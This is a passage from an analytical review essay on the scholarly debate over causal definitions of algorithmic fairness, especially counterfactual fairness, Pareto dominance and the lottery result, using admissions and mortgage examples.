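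An example in the note shows what the filter is supposed to let through. Two applicants have the same test score, but one has a disability that halves the time available for study. A predictor can combine the scores each applicant would have had with and without the disability. Say both applicants scored 60, the first would have scored 75 without the disability, and the second would have scored 45 with it. If the predictor averages the two scores, the first applicant gets 67.5 and the second gets 52.5. The test score still counts, and the first applicant gets credit for overcoming an obstacle. This method requires a causal model that can estimate each applicant's unobserved score.

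Silva acknowledges that such an applicant may still be less likely to graduate, and might do better on a less demanding course, but objects to treating those odds as fixed and leaving the applicant to bear the consequences of failure. A university could make it easier to transfer to another programme, and a government or charity could cover part of the risk on a loan. This is a fair criticism of the admissions example, where each applicant's chance of graduating is an input that the college cannot change. It is less of a problem for the consequentialist approach in general, because a college could add such support to the options it compares.

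Nilforoshan and colleagues would probably answer that they tested a rule for decisions because others had proposed it as one. In their abstract, they describe the second family of definitions as limiting the effects of protected characteristics "on decisions". The abstract by Kusner and colleagues likewise defines when "a decision is fair towards an individual", and Silva acknowledges that it uses "decision" and "prediction" interchangeably.

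Other researchers still apply the definition to decisions. In *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a woman who scored 59 on a test and would have scored 50 as a man. Under their version of counterfactual fairness, she must have the same chance of admission as she would have had as a man. They treat fairness as one of several objectives and look for efficient compromises among them. Their review of related work does not mention Nilforoshan and colleagues.

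Whether the definition applies to scores or to decisions matters for Silva's own suggestions. One is to screen out extreme cases using an ordinary prediction, then rank the remaining applicants by a counterfactually fair score. If race affects who passes the screening, the final decisions will generally violate the definition as Nilforoshan and colleagues write it. Silva can accept that because he applies the definition only to the score. But a college that followed this advice could not claim that its admissions decisions were counterfactually fair.

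The defence also doesn't explain the lottery. Silva is right that a definition isn't at fault merely for permitting one, but in the admissions example a lottery was the *best* policy the definition permitted, because it excluded all useful information about the applicants.

### Passing citations and silence

Some researchers cite the paper without taking up its argument. *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists it with the work of Coston and colleagues among proposals that define fairness with causal models, although *Causal Conceptions of Fairness* argues against using such definitions as constraints. Plečko and Bareinboim's monograph *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2024) also includes it in the references.

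Tang and colleagues object to causal definitions for almost the opposite reason to the consequentialist one. They think these definitions focus too much on outcomes and too little on the process behind them. When a designer forces the total effect along the unfair paths to zero, the fitting procedure may also change the estimated strength of paths that nobody objected to. In a linear example, they show that two definitions with the same aim alter an acceptable path by different amounts, with no obvious reason to prefer either result. They would remove the influence of the objectionable steps and leave the rest of the process unchanged, though a policy that met this standard could still be Pareto dominated.

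Kusner, Loftus, Russell, Chiappa, Nabi, Shpitser, Imai and Jiang, whose definitions the paper also examined, do not appear to have published a reply that names it. Their silence is not evidence that they accept the argument or have an answer to it. Silva thanks Kusner, Loftus and Russell for comments on the 2024 note, but does not say whether they agree with it.

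## Whether the paper's test is a fair one

Some objections to the paper's test have never appeared in print and have to be worked out from the theorems. For example, nobody seems to have published a criticism of its use of prevalence. The published criticism is mostly about counterfactual fairness itself or consequentialism in general.

### Exact equality and the size of the loss

Theorem 1 shows that a better policy exists for almost every population, but not how much better it is. The theorem also applies only to exact equality. Suppose that, among applicants who would not graduate, a college admits 30.0% of one group and 30.1% of the other. Its policy fails counterfactual equalized odds, though few people would call it unfair.

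If the definition tolerated a gap of one percentage point, Theorem 1 would no longer hold, though nobody appears to have published the argument. If two groups have the same mix of scores and the same chances of graduating, a single cut-off satisfies counterfactual equalized odds exactly. It also produces as many graduates as possible, so a committee member who cares only about graduation would not prefer any alternative, and the policy is not strongly dominated. If the groups differ very slightly, a single cut-off still produces the most graduates, and the gap is still under one point. Every population close enough to the original is therefore an exception, so the theorem's conclusion cannot hold for almost every population.

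This helps only when the groups are similar. Suppose there are two groups of equal size and places for half of all applicants. In group A, half the applicants have a 90% chance of graduating and half have a 30% chance. In group B, half have a 60% chance and half have a 30% chance. The college admits everyone with a better than even chance:

| | Group A, admitted | Group B, admitted |
|---|---|---|
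| Applicants who would graduate | 75% | 67% |
| Applicants who would not graduate | 12.5% | 36% |

The college applied the same standard to everyone, yet the rates differ widely. It can narrow one gap by moving places from one group to the other. But as long as it fills its places efficiently, at least one gap stays at about 15 points or more, so tolerating a gap of one or two points would not change the result.

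Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. Error rates depend on both where the cut-off is and how far people are from it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues regard differences in error rates as an expected result of accurate predictions whenever risk varies between groups. They also believe their critique extends to approximate definitions. The example suggests that it does when groups differ a lot, but the argument about nearly identical groups shows that they are wrong when the differences are very small.

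Since ordinary equalized odds fails in the same way, it would be a mistake to read Theorem 1 as a case against causal reasoning.

The size of the loss has to be judged from examples. It can be large, as in the hospital care programme. To settle the question for admissions, someone would need to calculate from real records how large a tolerance a college needs before any efficient policy qualifies, and how much the college loses at smaller tolerances.

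Exactness matters even more for the lottery. Suppose that test scores are either high or low, and that a change of race would flip the score of one applicant in a hundred. A college admits every high scorer and no low scorers. A high scorer has a 100% chance of admission and would have had a 99% chance in the other group. Counterfactual fairness rules out this policy, and by Theorem 2 it permits only a lottery. If the definition tolerated a difference of one percentage point, the college could keep its policy.

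### What the same applicant would have scored

The lottery also depends on how a change of race would affect scores. Suppose belonging to the disadvantaged group lowers everyone's score by exactly 50 points, and the college sets cut-offs of 650 for the advantaged group and 600 for the disadvantaged group. An advantaged applicant with 660 would have scored 610 in the other group and been admitted either way, while one with 640 would have scored 590 and been rejected either way. The policy is counterfactually fair and makes full use of the test. It is also on the Pareto frontier if it fills the college's places and a disadvantaged applicant with 600 is no more likely to graduate than an advantaged applicant with 650.

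Nilforoshan and colleagues reply that constant shifts "would seem to be the exception rather than the rule", because race probably affects scores in complex ways that differ between people.

In their own simulation, the lottery depends on a single term in the equation for test scores:

$$T = 50 + 4E + 4M + E \cdot M + 7U_T.$$

Here $E$ is educational opportunity, $M$ is preparation for college and $U_T$ is random noise. A change of race along the path through opportunity to the test changes $E$ by 1 and does not change $M$, so the score changes by $4 + M$ points. For about two-thirds of the target group, that is between 2.6 and 5.4 points. Without the term $E \cdot M$, the change would be 4 points for everyone, and a college could satisfy the definition with cut-offs 4 points apart. Differences of a point or two in the effect of race are enough to force the lottery. This is an inference from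 the equations in the paper's appendix, and nobody seems to have raised it as an objection.

No data can show whether the effect is constant. Silva gives each person two potential scores, one for each group, which follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. Researchers see only one score for any person, so they can learn the average and spread for each group but not $\rho$.

If $\rho = 1$, everyone would hold the same position in the other group as in their own, and a college could admit people by their position within their group. If $\rho = 0.5$, an applicant two standard deviations above their own group's average would be expected to be only one above the other group's average, but could have had any score. Only a lottery then satisfies the definition, and the same is true if $\rho = 0.99$. Silva devised the example for the dispute over demographic parity and does not discuss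 the lottery.

Jørgensen and colleagues do make the connection, in an example where ability has the same distribution in both groups. A student's grade is their ability, plus or minus a fixed bias for their group, plus noise. Each student has two noise terms, one for each group they might have belonged to, and the two are imperfectly correlated. Jørgensen and colleagues would remove the bias and admit everyone whose corrected grade is high enough. They use a result from Nilforoshan and colleagues to prove that this policy is not counterfactually fair and that only a policy that ignores grades can be counterfactually fair.

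In another of their examples, interviewers rate candidates for a medical job. The ratings favour neither group on average, but a given candidate's rating would have been somewhat different had they belonged to the other group. Under path-specific fairness, the hospital apparently could not use the ratings at all, even though they contain no systematic bias. Jørgensen and colleagues also call it "arguably unrealistic" to assume that a counterfactual rating has only one possible value, which supports the authors' reply about constant shifts.

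Software for causal fairness often builds in that assumption anyway. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, use two programs that preserve ranks. Roughly, a loan applicant whose debts are at the 30th percentile for their own group is assigned the debts at the 30th percentile of the other group. Preserving ranks is convenient, but it requires assuming a value of $\rho$ that nobody can check.

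Silva would rather calculate a range of answers from all the plausible causal models. That better reflects the uncertainty, but an exact definition still leads to the lottery for every value of $\rho$ below 1. "Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences" is therefore right about counterfactual fairness as it defines it, unless supporters of counterfactual fairness are willing to stipulate that $\rho = 1$.

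Supporters could instead adopt a weaker definition. Jørgensen and colleagues describe an interventional version of path-specific fairness, which compares only the average chance of admission across the whole population. These averages do not depend on $\rho$. If the definition covers every path from race to the decision, a college in the admissions example could satisfy it by admitting the top half of each group, and that policy is on the Pareto frontier.

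Nilforoshan and colleagues write that policies satisfying weaker versions are typically still dominated under Theorem 1. But the theorem covers path-specific fairness only when $W$, the information held constant, takes at least two values. A comparison of overall averages holds nothing constant, so the theorem does not cover it. The drawback of this weaker version is that it guarantees nothing for any individual applicant.

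### Whose preferences count

In Nilforoshan and colleagues' theorems, the "everyone" who would prefer another policy means people who judge a policy by adding up the value of each admission, and who agree on how to rank applicants within each group. Applicants' own interests do not count. If a college replaces a lottery with cut-offs, an applicant with a low score loses a 50% chance of admission and has good reason to object. The theorems also leave out a committee member who would favour applicants from poor families over others of the same race with better prospects.

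They leave out anyone who values equal treatment for its own sake, too. Such a person might value a policy at

$$E[d(X) \cdot u(X)] - \kappa \cdot v(d),$$

where $v(d)$ measures how far the policy departs from equal treatment and $\kappa$ is how much the person cares about that. If $\kappa$ is large enough, this person prefers the best policy that satisfies the definition to every policy that violates it. With one such member on the committee, that policy is no longer strongly dominated. This follows from the definition of dominance, and no published reply to the paper seems to make the point.

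The general disagreement between consequentialists and deontologists is much older. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, describe deontological theories, which hold that some acts are wrong whatever their results, as constraints on the policies one may choose. Fairness definitions have the same form. Card and Smith find consequentialism useful for criticizing such definitions, but concede that no way of valuing outcomes is acceptable to everyone, and call the choice "inherently contested and political". They also describe the usual objection that defenders of deontological rules struggle to justify the particular rules they choose and must sometimes accept worse results.

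Consequentialists would put the concern for equal treatment into the utility function. As Jørgensen and colleagues observe, imposing a constraint already changes the utility function, in effect by giving forbidden policies a value of minus infinity. Someone who cares about equal treatment should therefore say how much they would give up for it. Few people would keep to a rule whatever the consequences, though a committed defender of a rule may reply that some principles should never be traded off. In the admissions example, part of the loss falls on the group that the rule is supposed to protect. It would help to ask people, including applicants from that group, to choose between the two classes after telling them how the college would select each one.

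Another objection is that outcomes matter, but the recorded ones may reflect past injustice. If injustice lowered one group's graduation rate, a college that maximizes graduation may perpetuate that injustice. Leininger and colleagues propose judging predictions by how well they would perform in an imagined world where the protected attribute has no effect on the outcome. They cite the 2023 article by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, but not *Causal Conceptions of Fairness*.

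They simulated credit applications in the real world and in the imagined one, then trained models with increasingly heavy penalties for differences between groups. Heavier penalties made the predictions worse on data from the real world but better on data from the imagined one.

They also tried the approach on 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022. Lenders had approved 67.9% of the White applicants and 48.6% of the Black applicants. Nobody has data from the imagined world, so they approximated it with the two rank-preserving programs. A model trained and tested on the original data ranked a random approved applicant above a random rejected one 71.6% of the time. On the adjusted data, the figures were 71.2% for one program and 71.3% for the other, and the gap between groups in predicted approvals fell from about 19 percentage points to about 1.

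These results are weaker evidence than they seem. The imagined world has no differences between groups, so penalizing such differences is bound to bring a model closer to it. The mortgage data also record whether the lender approved the loan, not whether the borrower repaid it, so they cannot show whether the adjusted predictions would lead to good loans. Leininger and colleagues justify the approach by assuming that differences between groups come entirely from past discrimination and biased data.

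Those two causes need different remedies. If the record is wrong, everyone should want to correct it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that arrests for minor drug offences overstate offending by Black people relative to White people, and they suggest predicting arrests for violent crime instead. But if the record is right and injustice caused what it records, a better measure will not remove the difference. A borrower who would have repaid in a fairer world may still default in this one, so Silva wants institutions to carry more of the risk.

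The two sides may disagree less about policy than about principle. If a college in the admissions example adjusted scores by rank and then admitted the best half of all applicants, it would again admit the top half of each group. Under the simulation's equations, a committee member would choose the same policy if they valued admitting one target-group student as much as roughly 0.2 graduates, which is close to the paper's value of 0.25.

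### Predictions and decisions

In a footnote, Nilforoshan and colleagues say that research on causal fairness is sometimes unclear about whether it concerns predictions or decisions, and that they consider only decisions.

Silva's objection that counterfactual fairness is a rule for predictions has some force against the Pareto test. If $\rho = 1$, a college could rank applicants by a counterfactually fair score and still have an efficient cut-off for each group.

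The objection is much weaker against the lottery result, because the argument for Theorem 2 doesn't rely on scarcity. Every step still works if a predicted first-year average replaces each applicant's chance of admission, so any prediction based on race and test score must be the same for all applicants if a change of race could lead to any score.

Silva would presumably answer by averaging a person's two potential scores, as for the applicant with a disability. But the college sees only one of the scores and has to estimate the other. Suppose $\rho = 0.5$ and an applicant scores two standard deviations above their group's average. The college estimates the other score at one standard deviation above average and predicts from the mean of the two, 1.5. Had the applicant been in the other group, they would on average have scored 1, and the college would have estimated the missing score at 0.5,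 for a mean of 0.75. The college's prediction therefore depends on race, although it would not if the college knew both scores.

This argument is an inference from Theorem 2 and Silva's own model, and neither side has published it. Silva could reply that the definition applies to the ideal predictor, and that errors in estimating it are a separate problem. An applicant might not see the difference, since they would have received a different prediction if they had belonged to the other group. The definition's supporters could resolve the ambiguity by specifying whether the college must recalculate its estimate when it imagines the applicant with a different race.
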